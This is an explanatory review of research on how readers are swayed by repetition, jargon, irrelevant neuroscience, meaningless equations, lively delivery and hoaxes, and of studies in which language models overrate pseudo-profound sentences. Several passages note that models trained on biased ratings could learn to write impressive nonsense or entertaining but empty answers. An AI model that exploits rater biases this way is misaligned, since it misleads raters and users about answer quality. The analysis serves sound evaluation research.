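Repetition mainly makes readers more inclined to judge any statement true, which signal detection theory calls a shift in response bias. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* notes that the 1977 study found higher ratings for repeated statements whether or not they were true, so repetition didn't help people tell true from false. Processing fluency may not fully explain this effect. Ye's group also discusses a theory that repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory, making a claim seem to fit better with what the reader already knows. That could help explain why repetition has a much larger effect than legibility.

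### Long words

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments to test whether using such language has that effect.

In the first experiment, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced only every third such word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the milder version −0.17 and the full-replacement version −2.1.

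Replacing words mechanically can produce bad English, so the students may have objected to misused words rather than long ones. To test this, Oppenheimer mechanically replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 if they read the simplified version and 4.26 if they read the original. If mechanical replacement were the problem, the simplified version should have been rated lower. In another experiment he changed only the font, and students thought the author of the same essay less intelligent when it was in an awkward italic (4.04) than in Times New Roman (4.50).

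The results mostly agree, but the evidence is thin. All the participants were Stanford students, in samples of 27 to 85. Oppenheimer reports the admissions result as significant at the 5% level, but the statistic he prints corresponds to a p-value of about .09. The font result is significant only on a one-tailed test. He also tested whether difficulty of reading explained the effect of vocabulary, and the result was statistically reliable in only one of three experiments. He notes that the students could probably understand the long words, and that readers who couldn't might react differently. Long words didn't help these authors, but it is less certain that they did much harm.

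### Irrelevant brain science

The psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues published the best-known experiments on technical ornament in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Participants read about a psychological finding and an explanation for it, then rated how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to 3. One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others, which just restates the finding. Some participants saw versions with an added statement that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in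 self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why knowing a fact should distort anyone's estimate.

Weisberg's group tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The novices and the students rated bad explanations higher when they included the brain statement. The experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

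Väth's group repeated the experiment online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The brain statement again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But unlike the original researchers, they found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Expertise didn't reliably widen the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations, and some experts gave the bad ones 2 or 3 points.

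The same researchers report a different result from a classroom version. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the brain statement and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged close to zero either way. The students saw only one of the 18 findings, and ratings in the online study varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so this result doesn't refute the general effect. But it does show the risk of drawing conclusions from one well-chosen example.

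A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that irrelevant neuroscience had an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations on laypeople. The true figure may be a little lower, because small studies that found no effect seem to be missing. Neuroscience improved people's impressions of a text more than it persuaded them. After outliers were removed, the effect was 0.28 when people rated quality, satisfaction or their own understanding, but only 0.09 when they said whether a text had convinced them. In one of the experiments, by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah in 2014, neuroscience made people feel that they understood the material much better, but made no difference to whether they found the flaw in the study described.

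The evidence that brain images sway readers is weaker than the evidence for text. A 2008 study by McCabe and Castel found that a brain image made an article's reasoning seem more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original, they found an effect of only 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, also found little support for the claim that brain images have undue influence. They add that an image may contain real information, in which case readers ought to find it persuasive.

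Technical vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the effect of neuroscience text either. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that longer explanations and explanations that mentioned neuroscience each satisfied readers more, but jargon such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than plain words such as "brain scans". Readers may think an explanation is deeper if it refers to smaller parts or a more basic science. Väth's group cites experiments in which irrelevant details of this kind improved ratings of explanations in several other sciences. People also prefer explanations that give a phenomenon an empty label, according to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*.

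### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested ornament that most readers couldn't follow. He used Mechanical Turk to recruit 200 American adults who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read two abstracts from respected journals, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Half of the participants saw the first abstract with an extra sentence at the end about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", including an equation, and the other half saw that sentence at the end of the second abstract. Eriksson had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything that the symbols could stand for.

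The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 21, which implies that many people preferred the abstract without it. The effect depended on what people had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
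| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation didn't sway people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson says the same of people with medical degrees, but there were only 16 of them, too few to tell. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training can't evaluate the equation, but he didn't test this, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

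Some of the added credit may have been reasonable. A reader who couldn't follow the equation still learned that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, which usually takes extra work and is sometimes a sign of care. The mistake was not noticing that the model had nothing to do with foragers or prisoners. This was also a single experiment with two abstracts, so it deserves less weight than the neuroscience research.

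### Why difficulty sometimes impresses

Sperber (2010) argues in *The Guru Effect* that readers of intellectual gurus often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". A reader who trusts an author assumes that a hard passage is worth the effort, and may credit the author with depth after failing to understand it. Sperber adds that people also come to trust an author because others do, so the effect can escalate across a population.

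Sperber's model would explain how readers respond to a respected author's obscure passages, but the experimental support is poor. In a direct test reported in *Persuasion and Pragmatics*, a credible source made people more favorable towards messages on which they had no strong views. The difficulty of the text had no significant effect, and the results did not support the model.

In another experiment, Oppenheimer gave each of 39 students either a simpler or a more complex translation of a paragraph by Descartes, and told only half of them who had written it. The students rated the author's intelligence out of 7.

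| | Simpler translation | Harder translation |
|---|---|---|
| Students told it was by Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Students not told who wrote it | 4.7 | 4.0 |

If difficulty adds to the reputation of a trusted author, the harder translation should have helped Descartes, or at least hurt him less than it hurt an unknown writer. It seems to have hurt him about as much. The experiment is small, and one translator may have been better than the other. The large effect of Descartes's name isn't very informative either, because students who have heard of him already know he was clever. Still, both studies suggest that prestige does more to protect an obscure text from harsh judgment than obscurity does to raise readers' opinion of it.

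An equation helped an abstract while long words hurt an essay, probably in part because the texts were hard in different ways. Oppenheimer's inflated essays were laborious from beginning to end. The ornament in the other two studies demanded very little effort, because Weisberg's statement about brain scans is smooth English and Eriksson's participants could skip the equation and read the rest of the abstract as easily as before.

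Pseudo-profound sentences are similar. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is easy to read but hard to explain, and participants in the rating studies didn't have to explain it. Scrambled versions are just as obscure but don't impress readers, so a sentence seems to need fluency as well as obscurity to impress them.

How difficulty affects readers also seems to depend on what they think caused it. Oppenheimer had 27 students read an application essay, some of them in a copy printed with low toner. Those students rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 among students with a clean copy, and were more willing to admit the applicant. He thinks they could see why the text was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcompensated. With so few students, the size of the difference means little, but his explanation is plausible and fits Silva and colleagues'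 finding that people can learn to interpret ease differently.

Readers have reason to mark an author down if they blame a text's difficulty on the author's style, but not if they blame the printer. If they blame the subject or their own lack of training, difficulty may even count in the author's favor. Oppenheimer's reasoning is that people normally assume a writer is being as clear as possible, so they infer that a hard text contains hard ideas. Eriksson's results fit this account, because people with mathematical training were better placed to see that the equation was at fault, not their own understanding. But neither Eriksson nor Oppenheimer varied whether readers blamed the subject, so this is still a conjecture.

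### Which effects carry over to AI answers

A person who compares two AI answers normally sees both in the same font and color, so legibility can't favor either. The effect of repetition is better established and could matter more. If a model makes the same false claim in many answers, a rater who has seen the claim before will probably find it a little more believable. Results from Bell and colleagues suggest that asking raters to check the accuracy of what they read would reduce this effect.

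Irrelevant technical text is the most worrying case, because the usual rating task is close to the conditions in which it sways people most. In the neuroscience meta-analysis, the effect was larger when the same people saw material with and without the irrelevant neuroscience (0.28) than when different people saw each version (0.18). Raters see two answers together, and they usually judge quality, which irrelevant neuroscience affects more than belief. If the 0.28 applied unchanged, an answer with irrelevant technical text would win about 58% of comparisons with an equally good plain one. The raters in Bharadwaj's sample favoured answers with jargon by a smaller margin. The jargon itself may not be the cause, since plain words about the brain worked just as well in the 2015 experiments by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins.

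Oppenheimer's results suggest that readers would judge a model less favorably for using needlessly long words. But these results are too weak to rely on as a safeguard, and a model can add an impressive sentence without making the rest of its answer harder to read.

Expertise is the best protection in these experiments, but it protects readers only in subjects close to their own. Scientists from other fields can also be swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, and resisting it seems to require at least a degree in a relevant subject. Raters who work through questions on many subjects are usually outside their own field, so hiring people with advanced degrees may not help much unless developers also match them to the questions.

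## Staged deceptions: the Dr. Fox lecture and the Sokal hoax

In a staged deception, the judges think the work is genuine and treat it like any other lecture or manuscript, whereas people who rate sentences in a psychology study know they are in a study. Researchers and pranksters have deceived conference audiences and journal editors this way, and their stories are probably the best-known evidence that educated people can mistake nonsense for expertise. But most hoaxers submit only nonsense, so they don't learn how the same judges would have treated good work.

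### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1970 the researchers Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor named Michael Fox give a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" at a conference at Lake Tahoe. They passed him off as Dr. Myron L. Fox of the Albert Einstein School of Medicine, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. Fox had often played doctors on television but knew nothing about game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. According to Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture* (2011), he prepared the talk only the day before, working from a *Scientific American* article, and deliberately filled it with waffle, made-up words and contradictions.

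Fox spoke for an hour and took questions for another half hour. He gestured, joked and referred to unrelated subjects. Eleven people heard the talk live, and the researchers later showed a film of it to 11 mental health educators and to 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course. Armstrong (1980) describes the 55 people as highly educated and reports that none of them realized the lecture was nonsense.

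Each group filled in a short questionnaire. David Walker's *Editorial* in the journal *ergo* lists several of the questions and how the majority answered. Most people said that Fox had used enough examples, organized his material well and put it across in an interesting way, and that he hadn't dwelt on the obvious. More than 90% said that he had stimulated their thinking. One person even claimed to have read his publications. (Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, gives the number as nine, possibly from a misread percentage, since one person in a group of 11 is 9%.)

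Naftulin and his colleagues published the results in 1973. In a passage that Berkun quotes in *Discovered*, they concluded that students' satisfaction may be little more than "the illusion of having learned".

The study doesn't support that conclusion. As Walker points out, nobody asked the audiences whether they had understood the lecture or what they had learned from it. Most of the questions were about Fox's manner, and someone who had seen through him could honestly have said that he seemed interested in his subject. Judging by the written comments, some people may have been lost. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the 1973 paper, quotes "Too intellectual a presentation" and a complaint that Fox left out relevant examples. One participant reads these as face-saving ways to admit having understood nothing. That seems likely, but a yes-or-no questionnaire can't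 confirm it.

The study also had no comparison lecture in which a real game theorist gave a sound talk with the same jokes and gestures. Audiences might have praised that talk more than Fox's, or no more, so the study doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart. They knew about mental health and education, not game theory, so the study also doesn't show that experts can't recognize nonsense in their own field.

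The talk may not have been empty. A viewer who commented on Berkun's post thought that Fox dropped the right names, explained most of his jargon, much of it correctly, and said many things that made sense in isolation. The viewer wanted someone who knew more game theory to check a transcript.

Few of the people who cite the study could have checked. Kurtz reports that the citation researcher Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited it, and that only five of the 48 who replied had watched the film.

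### Lectures that varied content and delivery

In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974), Ware himself acknowledged the main gap in the original study. He and Reed Williams wrote that without any measure of achievement, it was impossible to know whether the original audiences had suffered an illusion at all. They brought back the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Three were lively, with humor, warmth and enthusiasm, and three were flat. Within each set, one lecture covered 26 teaching points, one covered 14 and one covered four. Short stories, irrelevant examples and circular discussion filled the time left by the missing points.

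The researchers randomly assigned 207 students at Southern Illinois University, in groups, to the lectures. Each student watched one lecture with no introduction of the speaker, rated it on 18 items and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

| Delivery | Teaching points | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
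| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Removing 22 of the lecture's 26 content points lowered the flat lecturer's ratings by about 14 points but the lively lecturer's by only about four, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Ware and Williams concluded that ratings stop reflecting content when the delivery is seductive. But with about 35 students per lecture, the true drop for the lively lecturer could have been as large as ten points. It is safer to conclude that lively delivery made the ratings less sensitive to content, perhaps much less.

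Lively delivery also raised the test scores, by about three questions for the two fuller lectures and one for the emptiest. An engaging manner may help people pay attention and remember, so it isn't a pure style cue like Eriksson's meaningless equation. Students who saw the lively four-point lecture rated it about as highly as other students rated the flat 26-point one, and they weren't obviously wrong, since both groups scored 9.5 on the test.

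However, the test was an imprecise measure of what students learned from the lectures. Students who had heard only four of the 26 points still answered eight or nine questions correctly, so guesswork and prior knowledge must account for much of the scores. Ware and Williams also acknowledge that the lively lectures may have made students try harder on the test rather than taught them more.

*Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of 40 years of this research, describes later experiments in more realistic settings. In 1976 Williams and Ware offered students money for correct answers, and told half of them about it before the lecture. Lively delivery no longer affected test scores, but students still rated the lively lecturer well whatever he covered. In 1979 Perry, Abrami and Leventhal replaced the actor with a professor who lectured on the students' own subject. The students had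 a week with relevant texts before they retook the test and gave a second rating. The Dr. Fox effect appeared in only one of four groups, the students who could earn extra credit but hadn't studied the texts.

The form of the questionnaire also mattered. Marsh and Ware reanalyzed the earlier data in 1982 and found that the single total score had combined at least five different judgments. When they separated these, lively delivery mainly affected students' ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, which is reasonable, while content affected ratings of his knowledge. This pattern was clearest among students who expected a reward, while liveliness affected a broader range of ratings among those who didn't.

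But Meier and Feldhusen also asked about separate qualities in a 1979 experiment, and liveliness raised every rating, including those unrelated to enthusiasm. Content affected only the rating of how well the lecturer explained things. Separate questions can therefore help, but they don't reliably stop a good impression of one quality from raising the ratings of others. The role of incentives is also unclear, since Perry's group found the effect among students with something to gain and Marsh and Ware found it among students with nothing to gain.

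A meta-analysis of 12 such experiments, also from 1982, gives the best overall estimate. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry found that a lecturer's expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, and that the reverse was true of content. They warned that the experiments compared extremes of delivery, while most lecturers are somewhere in between.

### The original film again

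Naftulin's audiences might have praised Fox because they knew no game theory, because they had heard that he was an authority, or because people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, tested these explanations by showing the original film to several groups of university students. According to Kurtz, some students answered on six-point scales instead of yes or no, and some answered negatively worded questions, so that agreement counted against Fox. Others read a warning about the tendency to agree. One group watched the film without the introduction that presented him as a world expert, and another had already studied game theory.

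Every group still rated Fox favorably, even without the introduction, which suggests that his invented credentials weren't essential. Students who knew game theory also found him engaging, but they told the researchers that the content was meaningless, which partly resolves the doubt about whether the talk was really empty.

Peer and Babad then asked viewers whether they thought they had learned anything, which Naftulin's group had not done. Most said no, and the researchers concluded that the evidence ruled out "educational seduction". Kurtz reports that almost all the students said they hadn't learned, but Strømsø found in the detailed results that about 30% thought they had, so "ruled out" is too strong. He suggests that these students may have been bad at judging their own learning, as students generally are, and that Fox's charm may have had little to do with it. Comparison with a sound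 lecture would also have helped to settle this, because 30% for Fox would show considerable discernment if 90% of students reported learning something from a good lecture, but not if only 40% did.

Ware and Williams mention a similar, earlier anecdote about a lecturer who talked in confident generalities about a topic he didn't know. His students approved of him almost unanimously but later admitted that they couldn't recall anything informative he had said.

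One participant in the online discussion admits to giving enjoyable courses good evaluations despite knowing when they teach nothing. A rater like that isn't deceived, but a reward model trained on the ratings would still learn to favor entertaining answers.

### The Sokal hoax

In 1994 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, submitted an article titled "Transgressing the Boundaries: Towards a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" to *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. He claimed that physical reality is at bottom a social and linguistic construct, and that quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to reconcile quantum mechanics with the theory of gravity, has progressive political implications. He also treated the number π as a product of history. He supported these claims with long notes and many real quotations from well-known philosophers and critics.

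*Social Text* printed the article in spring 1996, in a special issue on the "science wars", a dispute about how far social and political forces shape scientific knowledge. Sokal promptly revealed in the magazine *Lingua Franca* that it was a parody, which he had written so that any competent physicist or mathematician would recognize it. The journal didn't use outside reviewers at the time, so no physicist had seen the article before publication.

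Two of the editors, Bruce Robbins and Andrew Ross, replied in the same magazine. They said they had thought the article "a little hokey" from the start, and had taken it for a scientist's sincere attempt to find support for his field in postmodern philosophy. They had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the notes, but he had resisted. They later decided the article would suit the special issue, where a physicist's sympathy for their side was interesting in itself. They also considered the deception unethical.

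This reply is self-serving, but if it is accurate, the editors noticed that the writing was poor and published it anyway because of who had written it. That is a different failure of judgment from finding depth in an empty sentence, and in some ways a worse one. The article's claim about π is clear and false, like the fake physical laws that Evans's group used, but other passages are so vague that a physicist couldn't have said whether they were true.

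In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (1998), Sokal wrote that little follows from the mere fact that his hoax was published. In his view, it shows that the editors of one rather marginal journal published an article on physics they couldn't understand, without asking anyone who could, because it flattered their views and came from what Robbins called a "conveniently credentialed ally". It doesn't show that cultural studies is nonsense, or even that its standards are generally low, which people would have to establish on other grounds. Sokal thought the quotations were better evidence than the hoax, since readers can judge for themselves whether they make sense.

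He is right that one acceptance proves little. If ten hoaxers each submitted a parody to a journal that accepted only 5% of such parodies, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Those who failed would have nothing to report, so the public would hear only of a success.

### Stings on many journals

Repeating a hoax at many journals shows how often they fail to catch it, which a single hoax can't do. The largest well-known attempt is John Bohannon's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, which *Science* published in 2013. Bohannon sent versions of a fake paper to 304 open-access journals, most of which charge authors to publish. Each version claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. The paper was dull and conventional, but its data contradicted its main claim that higher doses had more effect. Its control cells also hadn't received the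 alcohol used to dissolve the chemical.

By the time he wrote up the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62%. The other 49 hadn't decided or seemed to be defunct. Most of the decisions came with no sign that anyone had reviewed the science. Only 36 submissions drew comments that identified any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. For many of the journals, then, the sting measured whether anyone reviewed the paper at all rather than how well they reviewed it.

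Bohannon didn't send his paper to journals that charge readers instead of authors, so nobody can tell from his results whether those journals would have done better than open-access ones. Many readers still took the results as evidence against open-access publishing.

In 2018 James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose revealed that they had written 20 hoax papers for journals in gender studies and related fields. Journals had accepted seven and published four of those. Another seven were still in progress, and the hoaxers had given up on the other six. One published paper reported invented observations of dogs and their owners in parks in Portland, Oregon.

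Twenty papers are more informative than one, but the 35% acceptance rate is hard to interpret. The hoaxers revised their papers in response to reviewers and sent rejected ones to other journals, so journals had more than 20 chances to reject them. Several papers also relied on fabricated data. Reviewers normally have to trust that an author actually observed the dogs, and some of the observations might have been worth publishing if they had been real, even with a silly theory around them. The acceptance of these papers is therefore better evidence that reviewers trust authors than that they like empty prose.

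Computer-generated papers come closest to the sentences in the Bullshit Receptivity scale. In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that assembles computer science papers from stock phrases, and a conference accepted one of its papers without review. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé later identified more than 120 generated papers in published conference proceedings, and the publishers withdrew them. A specialist would need only a few minutes to see that such a paper makes no sense, so presumably no specialist read these papers for even that long.

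### The missing genuine submission

A hoax can prove that a judge is capable of failing. To find out how well the judge discriminates, a researcher must also submit genuine work that resembles the hoax in every respect except its substance. Bohannon's figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose that the journals in his sting would have accepted 95% of sound papers on the same subject. An acceptance would then multiply the odds that a paper is sound by 95/62, or about 1.5, which is a little useful. A rejection would be much more informative, since it would divide those odds by 38/5, or nearly eight. Now suppose that the journals would have accepted only 62% of sound papers. Both ratios become 1, and the journals might as well have tossed a weighted coin. His sting is consistent with either case. (The same gap separates response bias from sensitivity in the rating studies.)

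Rejecting a hoax paper also proves little about a journal's judgment, because a journal that rejected everything would pass the same test. In 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci ran nearly the reverse of a sting. They resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' names with invented ones and their prestigious institutions with unknown ones. Three journals recognized the articles. Of the other nine, eight rejected them, often for what reviewers called serious flaws in the methods. If those eight journals had been tested only with nonsense, their standards might have seemed high. The unfamiliar names may have contributed to the rejections, but Peters and Ceci changed the names on all 12 articles and so had no unchanged set to compare.

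Of these deceptions, Ware and Williams's lectures come closest to a properly matched comparison. The researchers kept the topic and the actor the same and varied the amount of content separately from the delivery. This let them see that a lively delivery both raised the ratings and made them a poorer guide to what the lecture contained. Naftulin's questionnaire and Sokal's parody could not have shown this, however many people they had fooled.

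Judges also have to be asked the right question. In *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), the mathematician Gordon Knight describes teaching as a relation between a teacher, content and a student. He argues that student ratings concentrate on how the teacher and student get along, and neglect the teacher's grasp of the content and what the student learns. Comparing two lectures that differ only in content wouldn't reveal much if the audience rated only the speaker's warmth and liveliness, because even a perfectly discerning audience would give both the same marks.

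Matched comparisons are hard to arrange with people. An editor who sees both a genuine manuscript and an empty version of it will become suspicious, so the versions have to go to different editors, and the researcher needs many editors to average out their differences. An AI judge, or an AI reviewer of research, can read each version in a separate session with no memory of the other, so researchers can easily add the comparison with a genuine version that a hoax lacks.

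## Language models given the same nonsense to rate

The simplest way to test whether a language model overrates empty text is to have it rate sentences that people have already rated. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind, on GPT-4 and five smaller models, in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023). Most of the models rated the empty sentences as more profound than people had. Later researchers have looked inside a model for signs that it distinguishes deep sentences from empty ones, asked newer models to grade ornate nonsense as literature, and asked them questions that make no sense.

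### The first direct test

Herrera-Berg's group used the thirty empty sentences from Pennycook's Study 2, a third of which are real posts by Chopra, along with ten motivational quotations and ten mundane statements. The models received the same instructions as the human participants, including the remark about "relevant websites", and answered on the same scale from 1 to 5. Because a model's output can vary between runs, the group repeated each test twenty times. They also tried two settings of the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and found no significant difference.

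Pennycook's sentences might have been in a model's training text, perhaps in an article that called them bullshit, so the researchers also tested thirty new statements from the same sources and thirty made by swapping nouns in the original sentences for related words. The ratings of the three sets did not differ, so memory of the published sentences probably doesn't explain the results. The swapped set may not have been entirely meaningless, since the example the researchers print from it, "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past", makes good sense.

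The models ranked the types of statement in the same order as people did, with mundane statements lowest, empty sentences in the middle and motivational quotations highest. But the models gave the empty sentences an average rating of 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people.

The paper is unclear about which models the 3.70 covers. The sentence reporting it refers to the language models overall, except Tk-Instruct, but according to the methods section, the main text gives statistics only for GPT-4. The figure may therefore not be an average across models, which is what writers who cite it usually need.

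The researchers also treat the midpoint of 3 as the line between profound and not profound, and conclude that people saw through the sentences while the models didn't. The labels on the scale don't support this, because people also found the sentences at least somewhat profound on average. Their average rating was between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and the models' was between "fairly" and "definitely". The gap of more than a point is still large on a five-point scale.

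The models' ratings of individual sentences also matched people's only loosely. When the researchers controlled for the type of statement, a model rating one point higher went with a human rating about 0.15 points higher. So a model that ranks the three types correctly may still poorly predict which of two aphorisms people would find deeper.

### Generous models and undiscerning ones

The ratings of the other statements help show whether a model rates everything highly or rates nonsense especially highly, and the models differed in this.

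| Model | Ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Higher for all three types, by similar amounts |
| Llama-2 13B, with and without RLHF | Higher overall, with the largest excess for empty sentences |
| Flan-T5 XL and Vicuna 13B | Higher only for empty sentences |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | Lower, including for motivational quotations |

People rate the motivational quotations about half a point higher than these empty sentences. If a judge rated every statement higher by the same amount, that gap would stay the same. But if it added a full point only to the empty sentences, it would rate them above the quotations, and a model trained on its ratings would learn to write nonsense.

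GPT-4 seems to have inflated its ratings of all three types of statement. The inflation didn't differ reliably between them, which is what response bias would produce. But with only ten quotations and ten mundane statements, the researchers could easily have missed a modest extra inflation for empty text.

The smaller models provide better evidence of a tendency to overrate empty text in particular. They still rated the quotations highest, but they inflated their ratings of empty sentences more, which narrowed the gap. They were much weaker than the models that developers now use as judges, so current judges may not share their failings.

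Tk-Instruct rated the nonsense lower than the other models did, but it also gave the motivational quotations low ratings, so its scores don't clearly show that it could tell the two apart. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,600 tasks, some of which involved detecting common sense, and Herrera-Berg's group suggests that this made it overly cautious.

### Prompts that changed the ratings

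Besides the original instructions, the researchers tried nine other prompts, two of which included worked examples. The shorter one gave "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity" as a sentence that is not profound because the combination of words provides no meaning. The longer one gave three such sentences. Both brought GPT-4's ratings of the empty sentences down to about the human level without significantly changing its ratings of the other types. They had less effect on the other models, which still didn't rate the empty sentences as people did.

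GPT-4 lowered only its ratings of empty text, which complicates the view that it was merely generous. A generous judge who becomes stricter should lower every rating, as Ruth would have done in the earlier example. GPT-4 could therefore distinguish the empty sentences from the others well enough to rate them differently when the prompt included examples. Without the examples, it may have interpreted the request to rate profundity as asking how profound a sentence sounds.

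A less flattering explanation is that GPT-4 could have learned to mark down anything about karma, the universe or external reality, because the examples share their vocabulary with the test sentences. The motivational quotations use plain words, so they would not have been marked down. A fair test would add sentences that use New Age vocabulary to say something clear, such as "Many Buddhists believe that karma affects rebirth". That sentence is hardly profound, so a set of real aphorisms by mystics would be even better. If GPT-4 marked those down as well, it would have learned from the examples to penalize the vocabulary itself.

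Reaching the human level is also a modest achievement, because the prompt told the model that sentences of this kind are bullshit. Pennycook's participants were not told this, and would presumably have given lower ratings too if they had been.

The other seven prompts were meant to encourage reasoning. One told the model to think step by step, and six told it to compare the statement with ordinary sentences, motivational ones or both before answering. None of them helped significantly. However, the researchers had each model produce only a single token, a unit of text that here held the rating. The models couldn't write out intermediate steps first, so the researchers tested the effect of telling a model to reason rather than the effect of reasoning.

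### The comparison of two Llama-2 models

Herrera-Berg's group compared Llama-2 13B with and without RLHF, and the RLHF version rated every statement more profound. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too credulous. If this were true in general, it would matter a great deal, because many AI judges have had such training.

The comparison is only suggestive because it involves one pair of models, and the chat version of Llama-2 had also been through supervised training on example conversations, which could have changed how it used the scale. A model without either kind of training hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so its ratings are harder to interpret.

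The change also looks more like a general rise in ratings than a greater susceptibility to nonsense. RLHF raised the ratings of both mundane statements about babies needing attention and pseudo-profound ones about cosmic wholeness. The statistical interaction between statement type and rater type, which measures how unevenly the model departed from human ratings, was slightly smaller in the RLHF version (an effect size of .09, compared with .13). If RLHF had specifically increased the appeal of empty text, that unevenness would probably have grown. A model that has learned to please users might well rate every kind of statement higher.

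### Depth and emptiness inside a model

A model's ratings don't show what information it had about a sentence. As a language model processes text, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called representations. If deep and empty sentences produce clearly different representations, the model has at least some information that could distinguish them, whether or not its ratings reflect it.

*Mapping 'Profundity' in LLMs*, a 2026 student study by Thomas at the University of Newcastle in Australia, looked for such a difference in Llama-3 8B. Thomas collected 200 quotations from authors such as Sophocles, Proust and Toni Morrison, and wrote a program to generate 200 empty sentences. Anthropic's model Claude helped write 200 mundane statements about things like sourdough and potted plants. For each sentence, Thomas averaged the numbers in Llama's last layer to get a single list of 4,096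 values. Thomas then trained a simple classifier to sort these lists into the three categories, and it was 98.33% accurate on sentences left out of the training. In the reported breakdown, it misclassified only two sentences, both real quotations, and labeled one of them an empty sentence.

But when Thomas compressed the 4,096 values to three to map the sentences, the profound and empty ones overlapped. The map's main axis correlated at .66 with concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can see or touch. Thomas concludes that the model represents the style that goes with profundity, such as abstract vocabulary, but not profundity as a distinct property.

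The classifier's high accuracy may have little to do with depth, because the quotations and the empty sentences came from different sources. Thomas's program filled 130 templates with words from a list of 500, producing sentences such as "Our inner self reveals itself as the doorway to compassion". At least 70 of the 200 sentences must therefore reuse a template. Unless Thomas kept sentences from the same template together when he divided the data, the classifier could have trained on one doorway sentence and been tested on another. Even if the test templates were all new, it would have already seen much of the word list in training.

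The quotations also used more common words. On Thomas's logarithmic scale of word frequency, they averaged 5.95 and the generated sentences 5.26, so a typical word in a quotation was about five times as common. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Thomas reports, a rule that used only word frequency would sort about 82% of the quotations and generated sentences correctly. That is well below 98%, but templates, rhythm and vocabulary could easily account for the gap. Thomas acknowledges that differences in style may explain some of the separation.

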